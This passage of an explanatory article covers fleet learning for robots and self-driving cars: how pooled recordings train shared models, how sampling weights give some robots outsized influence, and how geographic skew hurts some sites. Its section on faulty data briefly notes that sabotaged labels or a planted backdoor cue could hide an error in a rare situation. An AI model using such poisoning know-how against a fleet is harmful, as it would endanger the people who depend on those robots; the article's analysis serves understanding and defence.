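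Another test compared training on broad data with training on local data, a small set of about 8,500 picks in which other items often partly covered the target. On picks like these, a model fine-tuned only on the large general dataset scored 85.9, and one fine-tuned only on the small set scored 86.3. A model trained on the general data first and the small set afterwards scored 88.1. A vendor could reasonably try the same order with customers' data, although the two datasets here differed in how the robot chose its picks and did not represent two competing companies.

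Brain Corp, whose software runs floor-cleaning and stock-scanning robots, says its system builds a three-dimensional map of each location, while "learnings from every robot in the field are shared back to the whole fleet". The map has to be local because the position of a supermarket's shelves is of no use in an airport. The software also checks the AI's decisions against fixed physical and safety limits. If those limits work as described, a bad update could make a robot clean poorly or get stuck more often, but should not make it exceed them.

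The company calls its method "crowdsourced learning". Robotics & Automation News (2024) reported its claim that when one robot meets an unusual situation, this leads to improvements across the fleet. The company may retrain a model on the recording, or an engineer may read the report and rewrite a rule. Only retraining would make the method a fleet learning loop in the sense used here.

By its own count, Brain Corp has more than 50,000 robots to learn from. It also reports that average daily use rose 340% in warehouses and industrial sites between the third quarters of 2022 and 2024, compared with 16% in shopping malls. Customers ran the robots for longer, but that doesn't show that the robots improved or that shared data was the reason. Cleaning is also harder to score than picking, because a robot can follow its whole route and still leave a sticky patch.

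### What competing customers give one another

A customer that joins a shared pool gets a robot already trained on many kinds of packaging. In return, its robots' failures help improve its competitors' robots. The exchange is rarely equal. Early customers put up with more mistakes, while a company that joins later benefits from the corrections without supplying any. A retailer with unusual goods may contribute the most informative failures and get little back if nobody else stocks anything similar. Large sites may also dominate the training data.

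The contract determines what the vendor may do with the recordings. It may let the vendor use them for repairs at one site without letting it train a model for every customer. A careful customer would also ask whether the vendor can keep the recordings after the contract ends, and whether it can license the resulting model to someone else. Deleting the recordings later doesn't remove what the model learned from them. Vendors seldom publish these contracts, so outsiders usually can't tell what a customer agreed to. Some methods train a shared model without moving raw recordings off the site, but the model updates the site sends still contain some information learned from them.

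In August 2024, Amazon announced that it would receive a non-exclusive licence to Covariant's robotic foundation models. GeekWire reported that three of the founders and about a quarter of the employees were expected to join Amazon, while Covariant would keep operating independently. Some retailers whose warehouses supplied Covariant's data compete with Amazon for shoppers. Amazon could benefit from these retailers' recordings without receiving them, because a licensed model already contains whatever it learned from that data.

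It is hard to judge how much Amazon has gained from the licence. Neither of its 2025 picking studies was based on Covariant's model. Wang and colleagues started from publicly available weights, and the model that shifts Robin's picks used decision trees. But research papers can lag well behind what a company runs in its warehouses, and some of this work may have begun before the agreement.

### Robots that have to be useful first

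Makers of humanoid robots want the same loop for factories and homes, but they have trouble starting it. ETC Journal's *Fleet Learning in AI Humanoids* (2026) quotes Musk as saying of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, that "you can't equivalently just deploy Optimus [robots] that don't work" to gather data. A Tesla car with poor self-driving software is still useful because its owner can drive it, whereas a humanoid that can't do its job is of no use to its owner.

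Tesla proposes an "Optimus Academy", which ETC Journal describes as mainly a way of training robots before they go to work. Figure, another humanoid maker, puts more emphasis on learning from robots already in use. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, says its robots "share a neural network". ETC Journal explains that this means the usual arrangement, in which each robot runs a copy of centrally trained weights. Both companies are describing how their loops should work, and their accounts don't establish how much a robot at one workplace has improved robots at another.

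Google's waste-sorting robots worked in real offices but got most of their practice in classrooms, so dedicated training sites may supply most of the humanoids' data for some time. At a training site, robots can repeat a task all day, with staff employed to reset the room. But the robots may become good only at the rooms their makers have built, and a few hundred homes could contain furniture, pets and habits that no training site has reproduced.

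Homes also lack most of the simple checks that make warehouse data easy to label. In a warehouse, a scale can detect within seconds that a robot has picked up two items instead of one. No comparable sensor can detect whether a robot has tidied a bedroom to its owner's satisfaction, and two people who share the room may disagree about whether it is tidy. The robot's maker can ask the owner, pay someone to review the video, or train another model to judge it. Human review is slow and intrusive, while a model could apply the same wrong standard of tidiness to every household the fleet serves.

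## How pooled experience changes the shared model

Once the recordings have labels, the learner has to turn them into new model weights. It does this by reducing a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the label. With n robots in the fleet, the learner tries to make this total as small as possible:

L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … + wₙLₙ(θ)

The symbol θ stands for all the model's weights. L₁(θ) is the model's average loss on recordings from robot 1, and w₁ is that robot's sampling weight, here the share of training examples that come from it. The sampling weights add up to 1.

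After each batch, the learner adjusts every model weight slightly to reduce the loss, because no formula gives the best θ directly for a large network. A robot with a sampling weight of 0.1 supplies a tenth of the examples in an average batch, regardless of fleet size. The robot's effect on each step also depends on how badly the model fits its recordings, because examples that the model already predicts well hardly change the model weights.

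Unless engineers adjust the sampling weights, robots that collect more data have more influence on the shared model. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran 96 robots for a working day and collected 9,834 episodes. The slowest robot completed 45 and the busiest 222. If every episode counted equally, the busiest robot would have had 2.3% of the influence and the slowest 0.5%, although each was about 1% of the fleet.

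One way to equalise the robots' influence is to wait for an episode from every robot before each update. Yu and colleagues replayed the day's timings under that rule and found that the fleet would have collected only 33% as many episodes, because every round lasts as long as its slowest robot. Changing the sampling weights can do this without making any robot wait.

### HG-DAgger and RECAP

The loss also depends on which actions the learner treats as good. The fleet experiments of 2026 build on two existing methods for identifying good actions, HG-DAgger and RECAP.

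In HG-DAgger, the loss measures how far the policy's predicted movement is from the human correction. Versions of the method differ in which recordings they train the policy to copy. Yu and colleagues used a one-second stretch of movement only if the person was in control for all of it. They also skipped the start of each takeover, when an operator may hesitate or jerk the controls.

One research team noticed that 5% to 10% of the samples in a training batch had unusually high losses, and added a filter that leaves such samples out of the update. The team points out that a high loss doesn't prove that the person correcting the robot did something wrong. It may come from a clumsy correction, or from a good correction of something the model hasn't learned yet.

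RECAP, a reinforcement learning method from 2025, scores actions by what follows them. It trains a *value function*, a network that estimates, from a given moment in an attempt, how well the attempt will end. The *advantage* of a short run of actions is the reward received along the way, plus the predicted value afterwards, minus the predicted value before. If the predicted value rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while a robot lifts a kettle, and the robot receives no reward during the lift, the advantage of the lift is 0.1.

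RECAP marks the actions with the highest advantages as good (the top 30% in the versions tested on these fleets) and the rest as bad, then trains the policy on both, with the mark as an extra input. During deployment, the robot's software always supplies the "good" mark. Failed attempts are useful in training because they give the policy examples of the "bad" mark. Human corrections always receive the "good" mark, whatever the value function predicts, so even a clumsy correction is treated as a good action.

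RECAP usually works in rounds, collecting data and then training. The 2026 experiments mostly did both at once. The table shows three of their set-ups: *SOP* from January, *Learning while Deploying* by Wang and colleagues from May, and Collective Experience Learning, which Yu and colleagues published in October.

| | *SOP* | *Learning while Deploying* | Collective Experience Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
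| Robots in the largest run | 10 | 16 | 96 |
| Tasks per model | 3 families of tasks | 8 | 1 |
| Time spent learning on the job | 3 hours | 4 hours | 7 to 8 hours |
| Training steps between releases of new weights | 25 | 50 | 500 |
| Main source of improvement | Human corrections | Estimated values of actions | The robots' own successes |

### SOP: an equal share for every task

*SOP* describes a system that runs an existing training method continuously, and tests it with both HG-DAgger and RECAP. Each robot uploads an episode as soon as it ends. A learner in the cloud trains without pausing and publishes new weights, which usually reach the robots within seconds to tens of seconds. The language part of the model stays frozen and only the parts that process images and produce movements change, so each update is about 780 megabytes, much smaller than the full model.

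The learner keeps two stores of data, one for old human demonstrations and one for live episodes. To choose a training example, it first picks a task at random, with equal probability for each. With M tasks, each task makes up 1/M of a batch on average, however many robots work on it. This prevents common tasks from displacing rare ones in training.

The learner then decides whether to take a live example of that task or an old one. The probability of taking a live one is

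p = exp(α·l_live) / (exp(α·l_live) + exp(l_old))

where l_live and l_old are the model's average losses on live and old examples of the task over the last 200 training steps. The factor α is greater than 1, which tilts the choice towards live data. Whatever the formula gives, the system keeps p between 0.2 and 0.8.

As an invented example, suppose α is 2 and both losses are 0.5. Live data then makes up 62% of the task's examples. If the robots meet something unfamiliar and the live loss rises to 1, the formula gives 82%, which the limit reduces to 80%. As the model learns to handle the new situation, the live loss and the share of live data both fall.

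Under this rule, *SOP* draws more live data for a task when the model fits that data badly, whereas the filter that Yu and colleagues used ignores the examples that the model fits worst. Drawing more live data makes sense when the high loss comes from a new kind of packaging. But if live recordings contradict the rest of the data, they produce a loss that training can't remove, and the task's live share can stay at the 80% limit. The limit ensures that a fifth of the task's examples still come from the old demonstrations.

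In the main experiment, four robots restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled cardboard boxes, all running the same model. With HG-DAgger, success reached 94% on groceries, 96% on laundry and 98% on boxes. RECAP had lower success rates, particularly on groceries, where the value function has to cover a very wide range of goods. In a separate test on groceries alone, four robots brought the model to 80% success in 72 minutes, compared with 174 minutes for one robot.

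The fleet was spread fairly evenly over the tasks, so no robot had much more influence than another. If each family counted as one task and its robots sent equal amounts of data, a laundry robot could fill at most 8.9% of a batch and a grocery robot 6.7%. Influence would be much less even if one task had a single robot and another had dozens.

### Learning while Deploying: values from success and failure

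Wang and colleagues wanted a fleet to learn from more than human corrections, because most of what robots record is their own successes, failures and half-finished attempts. They first trained the model on 652.5 hours of old recordings. About a third of this was failure data, including sessions in which people deliberately steered the robots into failure. Sixteen robots then collected about 60 robot-hours of live data while training continued.

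During the live stage, each batch was roughly half old recordings and half live ones. The live store was much smaller, so the learner drew each recording in it more often. If the learner drew evenly within each half, then by the end of the four hours it was drawing an hour of live data about 11 times as often as an hour of old data. Under the same assumption, the ratio was at least 80 after the first half hour, when 16 robots could have recorded at most 8 robot-hours. Early events in such a session therefore have an unusually strong effect on the model.

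The robot's only reward is 1 at the end of a successful attempt. Making a pot of tea takes several minutes and thousands of small movements, and only the last is rewarded. A network called the *critic* learns to estimate how much each movement contributes to eventual success. It is trained to score a movement almost as highly as the situation it leads to. The final pour scores well because success follows it. Over many training steps, lifting the kettle comes to score well because it leads to the pour, and the estimates gradually spread back to the start of the task.

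The score of a situation is harder to define, because robots in the same situation have gone on to do different things, some good and some bad. An average could hide a rare but repeatable success. Wang and colleagues therefore trained another network to predict the spread of scores among the recorded movements, and used a point near the top of that spread. In the live stage, this point was around the 90th percentile when the spread was narrow, and lower when the prediction was less certain. On the four long tasks, the method scored 0.91, compared with 0.78 for a version that predicted a single number.

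Wrongly high scores raise an average gradually, but they can leave a percentile unchanged until there are enough of them to make it jump. In an invented example, the critic should score each of 100 recorded movements at 0.5. If it wrongly scores five of them at 1.0, the average rises to 0.525 and the 90th percentile stays at 0.5. If it wrongly scores 15 at 1.0, the average rises only to 0.575, but the 90th percentile jumps to 1.0. The learner then treats success from that situation as certain, and every movement that leads there gains a higher score. Real estimates are less tidy, but a modest number of attempts wrongly marked as successes, by mistake or sabotage, could matter more than their share of the data suggests.

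To improve the policy, the learner uses the critic to estimate how the score would change if the arm moved slightly differently, then adjusts the policy towards movements with higher scores. A penalty keeps the policy close to a fixed reference policy trained on demonstrations. In the live stage, training changes only the part of the policy that produces movements. This limits the damage that bad live data can do to how the policy processes images and instructions, but all eight tasks share the part that changes.

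The finished model averaged 0.95 across the eight tasks. A policy trained only on demonstrations averaged 0.76, and HG-DAgger and RECAP each reached 0.85. The new method had already reached 0.88 after the first stage, which used only old recordings, so live experience added about 0.07.

These averages mix two kinds of score. The four grocery tasks were scored pass or fail. On the long tasks (making tea, juice and cocktails, and packing shoes), evaluators scored each step, giving half a point for a step that needed a retry or came out slightly wrong. A robot that fails one of seven steps and does the rest perfectly scores 0.86, even if the failed step was serving the tea. The 0.91 average on long tasks therefore doesn't mean that robots completed 91% of them.

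### Collective Experience Learning: using failures to choose which successes to copy

Yu and colleagues wanted to avoid further human corrections because a fleet of 96 robots would need many people ready to take over. They still relied on people at the start, using demonstrations and HG-DAgger to produce an initial policy for each of five tasks: arranging flowers, folding T-shirts, charging a phone, assembling a stool and packing a phone into its box. After that, the policies learned from the robots' own movements, and operators only reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

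Much of a successful attempt consists of things the robot already does well, and copying those parts again teaches the policy little. The training method, called FERT, therefore uses failures to find the parts worth practising, instead of copying every success equally.

In one published example, the robot's left arm keeps adjusting the angle of the phone box's lid until the lid topples over. The software takes up to three seconds of that recording, stopping a third of a second before the end to leave out what happened after the failure. It describes each frame by the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. Then it searches the stored successes from any robot for the most similar stretches, allowing for differences in speed. It usually keeps the ten closest, adds a second of movement on either side, and raises their priority in training. The policy practises placing the lid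 by copying robots that managed it, and never copies the failed movement.

The priority of each short piece of a successful attempt follows a simple rule:

new priority = 0.88 × old priority + overlap

The overlap is 1 if the piece lies wholly inside a retrieved stretch, 0 if it lies outside, and a fraction if it crosses the edge. The learner draws pieces in proportion to their priority. A new piece starts with a priority of 0.5, which rises to 1.44 if the piece is retrieved after the next failure and falls to 0.44 if it isn't. If one new piece is retrieved after each of 20 failures and another never is, their priorities end at about 7.7 and 0.04, and the learner draws the first around 200 times as often.

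A robot's influence on the shared model can therefore differ greatly from its share of the episodes. Two of the 96 robots failed most of the time on the recorded day. A robot like that supplies few movements to copy, but its failures affect which movements the whole fleet practises. A single odd attempt that an operator marked as a success can also have a lot of influence if it resembles a common failure.

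Sampling weights made a large difference in an experiment with 16 robots packing phones. The initial policy succeeded in 79.2% of attempts. With FERT, success rose to 86.7%. When the researchers turned off retrieval and copied all successes equally, it fell to 64.2%. Both runs used the same data collection procedure, and every movement the learner copied came from an attempt marked as successful. Each figure rests on 120 trials, so the exact gap between the runs is uncertain, but it is too large to be explained by chance alone.

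Yu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for favouring difficult stages. In their simplified model, a task has several independent stages and succeeds only if all of them do. The benefit of training on a successful example of a stage grows with the square of that stage's failure rate, so a stage that fails 20% of the time offers 100 times the benefit of one that fails 2% of the time. The proof covers one small update and assumes the retrieval gives more weight to stages that actually fail more often. That assumption may not hold if operators mark attempts wrongly.

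More frequent updates did not always help in this experiment. Sending out new weights every 500 training steps gave the 86.7%, while updating every 100 steps gave 75.0% and every 1,500 gave 80.0%. Very frequent updates may leave too little experience from each version of the policy. *SOP* and *Learning while Deploying* used much shorter intervals with good results, but their training steps aren't directly comparable.

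With all 96 robots, phone packing reached 98.3% success. Across the five tasks, success with the largest fleets ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%. The tests used two robots that had contributed no training data, so the improvement carried over to other machines. All were the same model of robot, though, and each task had its own policy.

Small fleets sometimes made the policy worse. Success at packing phones fell from 79.2% to 50.8% with four robots and to 70.8% with eight. The largest drop came in the earlier stage of human corrections. The stool-assembly policy succeeded in 63.3% of attempts before that stage, but in 2 of 120 after HG-DAgger with one robot. Yu and colleagues suspect that the policy had adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. That robot had a sampling weight of 1 in the total loss, so no other live data offset its peculiarities.

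Corrections from one robot did improve the flower and T-shirt policies, so the danger depends on the task. As in *SOP*, the bigger fleets also collected more data, so variety may not explain all of their advantage.

### One robot out of 96

Sampling every task equally can give one robot far more influence than you would expect from the size of the fleet. The following invented example combines the 96 robots of Collective Experience Learning with the sampling rule of *SOP*. It could not have happened in the October experiment, because each task there had its own model.

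Suppose one shared model covers five tasks, and the learner gives each task a fifth of every batch. Ninety-five robots work on four of the tasks, and a single robot does the fifth. If live data fills 80% of the fifth task's share, that robot supplies 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of every batch. If all the robots contributed equally, it would supply about 1%. The other 95 robots can supply at most 0.7% each on average, so the single robot has roughly 24 times the influence of a typical robot on the other tasks.

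Now suppose a fault puts every target position that this robot records 20 mm too far to the left. All five tasks begin with the same reach towards a tray, and the model treats those reaches as one situation. The other recordings are correct. If x is how far to the left the model learns to reach, and the loss is the squared distance from the target, training minimises

0.84 × x² + 0.16 × (x − 20)²

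The minimum is at the weighted average of the targets, so x = 0.16 × 20 = 3.2 mm. Every robot in the fleet now reaches 3.2 mm too far to the left, including the 95 that have no fault. If all the robots had been given equal sampling weight, the error would have been about 0.2 mm.

The sampling rule allows a share of at most 16%, but a fault like this tends to push the share towards that limit. After training, the model's output is still 16.8 mm from the faulty robot's targets and only 3.2 mm from the other robots' targets. The live loss on the fifth task stays high, so the rule keeps drawing live examples of it.

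The least-squares calculation simplifies how these robots work. The policies in all three experiments turn random noise into a movement, which lets them learn several different movements for the same situation. Such a policy could reach correctly most of the time and miss by the full 20 mm on about 16% of attempts, which gives the same average error as missing by 3.2 mm every time. If the gripper can tolerate 5 mm, the steady 3.2 mm error causes no failures, but the occasional 20 mm error makes about one attempt in six fail.

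### Diluted, spread or hidden

The result changes if the model can tell the faulty robot's situation from the others. What counts then is how much of the data on that particular situation is bad. With the same sampling weights and the same least-squares loss, the errors would be:

| What the model can tell apart | Error on the fifth task | Error on the other four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: all five reaches look the same | 3.2 mm | 3.2 mm |
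| The tasks, from their written instructions | 16 mm | 0 mm |
| The faulty robot's workstation, from its background | 20 mm at that workstation, 0 mm elsewhere | 0 mm |

In the middle row, 80% of the examples for the fifth task come from the faulty robot and 20% from correct old demonstrations, so the error on that task is 0.8 × 20 = 16 mm. Any robot that later does the fifth task will make the same error. The average over the five tasks is still 3.2 mm, but because the model can tell the tasks apart, all of the error falls on the fifth.

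Bad data is *diluted* when training includes many correct recordings of what the model treats as the same situation. If all 96 robots do the same job with equal sampling weights, one faulty robot shifts the fleet by about 0.2 mm, and adding healthy robots reduces this further. Most of people's confidence in large fleets depends on this case.

Bad data spreads when it has a large sampling weight or when no other data contradicts it. Suppose the fifth task is new and has no old demonstrations. A model that recognises the task has only the faulty recordings to learn from, so with enough training its error approaches 20 mm, even if the task makes up just 1% of each batch. Adding a thousand robots doing other jobs would not correct the error. The single-robot stool experiment was probably a case of this kind, although its recordings were narrow rather than wrong.

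Bad data is hard to detect when the model associates it with a rare situation. Performance elsewhere stays the same, so the fleet's average success rate barely changes. Better cameras and larger models may increase this risk, because a model that detects finer differences can confine an error to fewer situations. This spares robots in other situations but makes the error harder to find. A planted backdoor cue works the same way, except that someone chose the situation deliberately.

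Real models usually fall between the cases in the table. A network that partly distinguishes two workstations will carry part of an error from one to the other, and engineers can't work out how much from the sampling weights alone. They can retrain the model without the suspect robot's data and compare the two versions, but they have to include the situations where the error appears. In the last row of the table, the two versions would behave identically at every other workstation.

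## Skew toward a few cities, sites and customers

A shared model can work badly at some sites even when the fleet has no faulty robots or attackers. The usual reason is skew, the over-representation of some places in the training data. A warehouse that records 30% of the episodes is over-represented by a factor of six if it does only 5% of the fleet's work, but not over-represented if it does 30%.

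Public driving data illustrates how lopsided a pool can be. NAVSIM, a widely used test for driving models, draws on recordings from four cities. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) report that 74% of NAVSIM's training scenes come from Las Vegas and 6% from Singapore, the only one of the four cities where people drive on the left.

### How a pool becomes lopsided

The simplest cause of skew is sales, because a company that sells most of its robots in one country gets most of its recordings from there. Running hours also matter, since a warehouse with a night shift may record twice as much as one without. Even identical robots can record very different amounts, as the 96 in Yu and colleagues' experiment did.

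The skew can also differ between kinds of data from the same fleet. In Tesla's figures for 2025, Europe accounted for about 26% of the miles people drove manually in Europe and North America in cars with active safety features. Europe accounted for about 0.04% of the miles Full Self-Driving drove on the Hardware 4 computer (756,000 miles, against 1.9 billion in North America), and Tesla's own engineering fleet drove all of the European miles. Tesla can therefore find plenty of human driving to copy on both continents, but nearly all interventions must come from North America.

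Highways also made up a larger share of the system's North American miles in 2025 (63%) than of the miles people drove by hand (46%). The system's highway share was 73% in the first quarter of 2024. Tesla attributes the drop to a software release at the end of that year, so a new version of the model can alter the skew in the data for the next one. Drivers may also switch the system off on roads where it does badly.

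These figures count miles driven, not clips uploaded. Tesla says it can't currently break them down by weather, time of day or traffic density, so the filing doesn't show how much of this driving took place in snow or at night.

A company can also add skew by choosing which recordings its staff review first. In July 2024, Business Insider reported that Tesla had prioritised data from Elon Musk's cars and from drivers who post videos of the software online. The report, summarised in Electrek's *Tesla insiders say Elon optimized Full Self-Driving routes for himself and influencers*, drew on interviews with more than a dozen current and former workers, all but one of them anonymous. Several annotators said they had worked on routes around the premises of Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter. Three workers said data from "VIP" drivers sometimes went into separate queues.

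One worker disputed that annotators could know whose car a clip came from. Others thought the practice made sense because these drivers push the software to its limits. A queue for particular drivers is hard to reconcile with the anonymity Tesla promises owners, but staff could recognize a well-known route from its location alone.

None of this shows that the software drove better on the favoured routes. Electrek's writer had found it worse in Quebec and the American Northeast than in videos from California, and suspected that Tesla trained it mostly on west-coast roads. But he was comparing his own and his friends' drives with videos that other people had chosen to post.

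Some data never reaches the pool because a law keeps it in the country where the robot recorded it. Chinese rules that took effect in October 2021 require carmakers to store "important data" in China and to pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. The category includes video of the car's surroundings that shows faces or number plates, as most street footage does. A foreign carmaker therefore has to train in China, blur the recordings, seek approval or do without them. The rules may be one reason Tesla used no Chinese data to train its first Chinese version. A contract that forbids a warehouse robot vendor to train on a customer's recordings has much the same effect.

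### Missing coverage and conflict

A model trained without any recordings of snow may still drive well in it if snow resembles something in the training data, but the training doesn't ensure this. Adding recordings of snowy roads fills this gap in coverage. Because snow is visible in the model's input, the new recordings need not change how it drives on dry roads.

Conflict is harder to fix. It occurs when two places need different actions in scenes that look the same to the model, so correct data from one teaches the wrong action for the other. Suppose two warehouses use identical trays. At the large warehouse, a scanner stands just outside the camera's view on the left, so robots should put each parcel at the left end of the tray. At the small one, the scanner is on the right. The large warehouse does 90% of the fleet's work and supplies 90% of the training examples.

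Let the distance between the two correct positions be 1, and let x be the position the model learns, measured from the large site's correct position. If the model has one output for both sites and the loss is the squared distance, training minimises

0.9 × x² + 0.1 × (1 − x)²

The minimum is at x = 0.1. Parcels at the large site land a tenth of the gap from where they should be, and parcels at the small site land nine-tenths of the gap away. Engineers can raise the small site's sampling weight, but this only moves error from one customer to the other:

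| Small site's share of each batch | Error at the large site | Error at the small site | Fleet's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The first row has the lowest fleet average because nine in ten parcels are at the large site. A vendor that looks only at that average would choose this row, leaving the small customer with most of the error. Equal weighting treats the two customers alike, but it makes the large site's error five times as big and nearly triples the fleet's average squared error.

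Equal weighting may not even help the small customer. If the gap is 10 cm and the scanner can read a parcel up to 2 cm out of place, then in the first row it reads every parcel at the large site and none at the small site. In the last row every parcel is 5 cm out of place, so the scanner reads none at either site.

With the original weights, a policy that can choose between several movements, like those in the 2026 fleet experiments, would instead use the left end in about 90% of attempts at both sites. That would be correct about 90% of the time at the large site and 10% at the small one. With equal weights, the policy would choose the correct end half the time at each site.

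The conflict disappears once the model can distinguish the sites. If the input includes a site code, the model can learn x = 0 for one warehouse and x = 1 for the other, and improving accuracy for one customer no longer reduces it for the other. A wider camera view that included the scanner would also work, and it would help at a third warehouse that the model has no code for.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* while training a robot-arm policy in simulation. To teach it that one instruction can require different movements in different scenes, they added mirrored copies of the training scenes. Mirroring a scene from front to back changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, and the policy's success rate on its original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The rate recovered when they mirrored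 the scenes from left to right or shifted the objects as well, which made the two versions look different.

### Training in one city and driving in another

Self-driving researchers have long studied skew by training a model in one place and testing it in another. *Train in Germany, Test in the USA* (2020) found that software trained on German recordings to locate cars in three dimensions did much worse on American ones, mainly because American cars are larger. A simple correction for average car size recovered much of the lost accuracy.

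Newer studies test models that plan the car's path. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a model trained only on data from Boston. Its planned path was an average of 0.61 metres from the human driver's path in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 metres from it in three districts of Singapore. Its collision rate rose from 0.01% in Boston to between 0.10% and 0.51% in the Singapore districts.

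The Boston test may have been too easy, however. The recordings come from a public collection called nuScenes, and Poh and colleagues cite earlier research that found its standard training and test sets overlap geographically by about 85%. If the researchers used these sets, their model had probably trained on many of the Boston streets where they tested it.

Poh and colleagues measured how much such an overlap can matter in NAVSIM, where 89.6% of the test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They redrew the split so that training and test scenes came from separate parts of each city. They then used 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set to compare models trained under the old and new splits. The score is out of 100 and partly reflects whether the car stays on the road and avoids collisions.

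The three models that used cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower under the new division. A model without sensors, which can't recognise a place, lost only 1.5 points. For the model with the largest drop, the gap was 6.9 points at places that a training drive had passed under the old division, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Models trained under the old division also predicted stretches of road that no camera on the car could see, so they had evidently memorised the streets.

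Data can therefore be skewed toward particular streets as well as particular countries. A model trained on many drives through one suburb may learn that suburb's layout and be no better in the next one. This makes the claim about Musk's routes more plausible, because extra training on a route could improve driving only there, but it is not evidence that this happened at Tesla.

In another experiment, Poh and colleagues left Pittsburgh out of the training data. Two models then scored about 11 points lower in Pittsburgh and less than one point lower in the other cities. Pittsburgh supplies a fifth of the original test scenes, so the overall average would fall by only two or three points.

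This finding is in dispute. Löwens and colleagues had also removed Pittsburgh but found no drop, and they concluded that memorised locations were unlikely to explain good scores. They used a different model and tested it partly on artificial images of scenes from positions off the original route. Poh and colleagues tested on the original recordings and acknowledge that they can't tell from their results whether the effect would persist with such images.

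In both experiments the models planned a path, but their mistakes did not affect what happened next. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator in which mistakes did have that effect. A policy trained by imitation on 3,200 short scenarios from Boston reached its goal in 42% of tests in Singapore and left the road in 36%. But a policy trained on the same number of Singapore scenarios reached its goal in only 55% of tests there. Most of the Boston policy's failures therefore probably came from too little data of any kind, and about 13 percentage points from the change of city.

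The same researchers also tested the reverse case. In one example, a policy trained in Singapore kept to the left in Boston and caused a head-on collision. This is the same problem as with the tray, except that the driving policy had information about the lanes around it and could in principle have told the two cities apart.

### More rooms or more recordings

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) compared recording more demonstrations in the same rooms with recording them in new rooms. It used more than 40,000 demonstrations, mostly of pouring water and of placing a computer mouse on its mat. Performance in unfamiliar rooms kept improving as the number of training rooms grew, roughly following a power law in which each doubling of the number of rooms removed a similar fraction of the remaining shortfall. More demonstrations in the same rooms helped at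 first and then made little difference.

With a different object in each room, performance levelled off at about 400 demonstrations for 8 rooms and 1,600 for 32. The researchers recommend 50 demonstrations in each of 32 rooms. Policies trained this way succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts at four tasks in rooms they had not trained in. The researchers estimate that scoring 0.99 out of 1 at placing the mouse would require 1,191 rooms, but they did not test this. Each policy also did only one fairly simple task.

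Chen and colleagues found something similar with a physical robot arm, using 400 demonstrations to train each policy. A policy trained on demonstrations from one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with objects in new positions, while one trained on demonstrations from several layouts succeeded in 35 of 40. The second policy was also trained with a new method that pairs related demonstrations, but in the team's simulations the varied data accounted for most of the improvement.

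The evidence on variety in driving data is weaker. Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, trained models to predict how traffic will move and tested them in Miami and Austin. A model trained on 63,000 scenarios from a mix of cities that included Miami and Austin had a lower prediction error than one trained on 63,000 scenarios from other cities alone, but the first model had local data as well as more varied data. The mixed model also beat one trained on 200,000 scenarios from Miami and Austin alone, but that comparison rests on a single training run that became unstable. A lower prediction error also doesn't necessarily mean better driving.

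### Does skew fade with scale?

Some developers expect skew to matter less as fleets and models grow. A large enough pool will contain thousands of examples of even rare situations, and a model trained on enough variety should learn general rules, such as following lanes, instead of local habits. Elluswamy's videos of Tesla's software driving in China without training data from China support this view, as do two studies from July 2026.

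The first is *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. The company trained a model on recordings of people using handheld grippers, then trained it further on robot data and tested it on four household tasks in unfamiliar environments. The success rate was 26% without the gripper recordings, 53% with an eighth of the 20,000-hour set and 75% with the full set. Gains shrank as the data grew, but the last doubling still added six points.

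These results don't separate the effect of more hours from the effect of more places. Xiaomi's whole collection is larger, at over 100,000 hours, and The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models* reports that it covers more than 1,700 environments. If the smaller samples also contained fewer environments, variety could explain much of the improvement. The result would then agree with the 2024 study and would not show that more recordings from the same few sites are enough.

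*TerraZero* (2026) offers more direct evidence that skew is not important. Its driving policy learned by trial and error in simulation, without human demonstrations. A version trained only on American cities scored 0.747 for realistic driving in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, almost the same as the 0.748 scored by a version also trained on Singapore. The researchers conclude that the policy follows whatever lanes are on the map and has no fixed preference for the right side of the road.

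The map resolves the conflict here, much as a site code would in the two warehouses. The policy that drove on the left in Boston also had lane information, but it learned by copying drivers who always kept left, so it could copy them with little use of that information. *TerraZero* instead rewarded progress along the road and varied how the simulated vehicles moved. How a model learns can therefore matter as much as the amount of data. Neither policy had to interpret camera images, but a Tesla does.

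Optimists could cite another result from Tesla's filing. Tesla reports that its system passed more than 99% of over 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six European cities, even though almost none of the system's driving had taken place in Europe. This is weaker evidence if Tesla had trained on those routes, because that kind of overlap between training and test data raised the NAVSIM scores.

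More data seems to reduce missing coverage when it comes from new places, but it does not remove conflict between sites. If both warehouses record ten times as much, their shares of the data stay the same, and the small site's error stays at 0.9 of the gap. A larger model may learn to use clues that distinguish the sites, but that isn't guaranteed. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026), researchers gave a small robot model called SmolVLA ten times as many demonstrations, with objects placed anywhere in the scene, and it did not meaningfully improve. A larger model did better, though its success rate remained low.

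The driving and robot models in most of these studies are much smaller than a large company's and were trained on far less data, so production models may well suffer less from skew. To show that, a company would have to publish results for the places that supply little of its data.

### Remedies and who pays for them

Reweighting is the easiest remedy to try, because engineers only have to change the sampling weights. It can help when a small site has good data that the model has barely learned from. But a site with 50 episodes still has only 50 after its weight goes up tenfold, and the model may memorise them, including their operator's habits.

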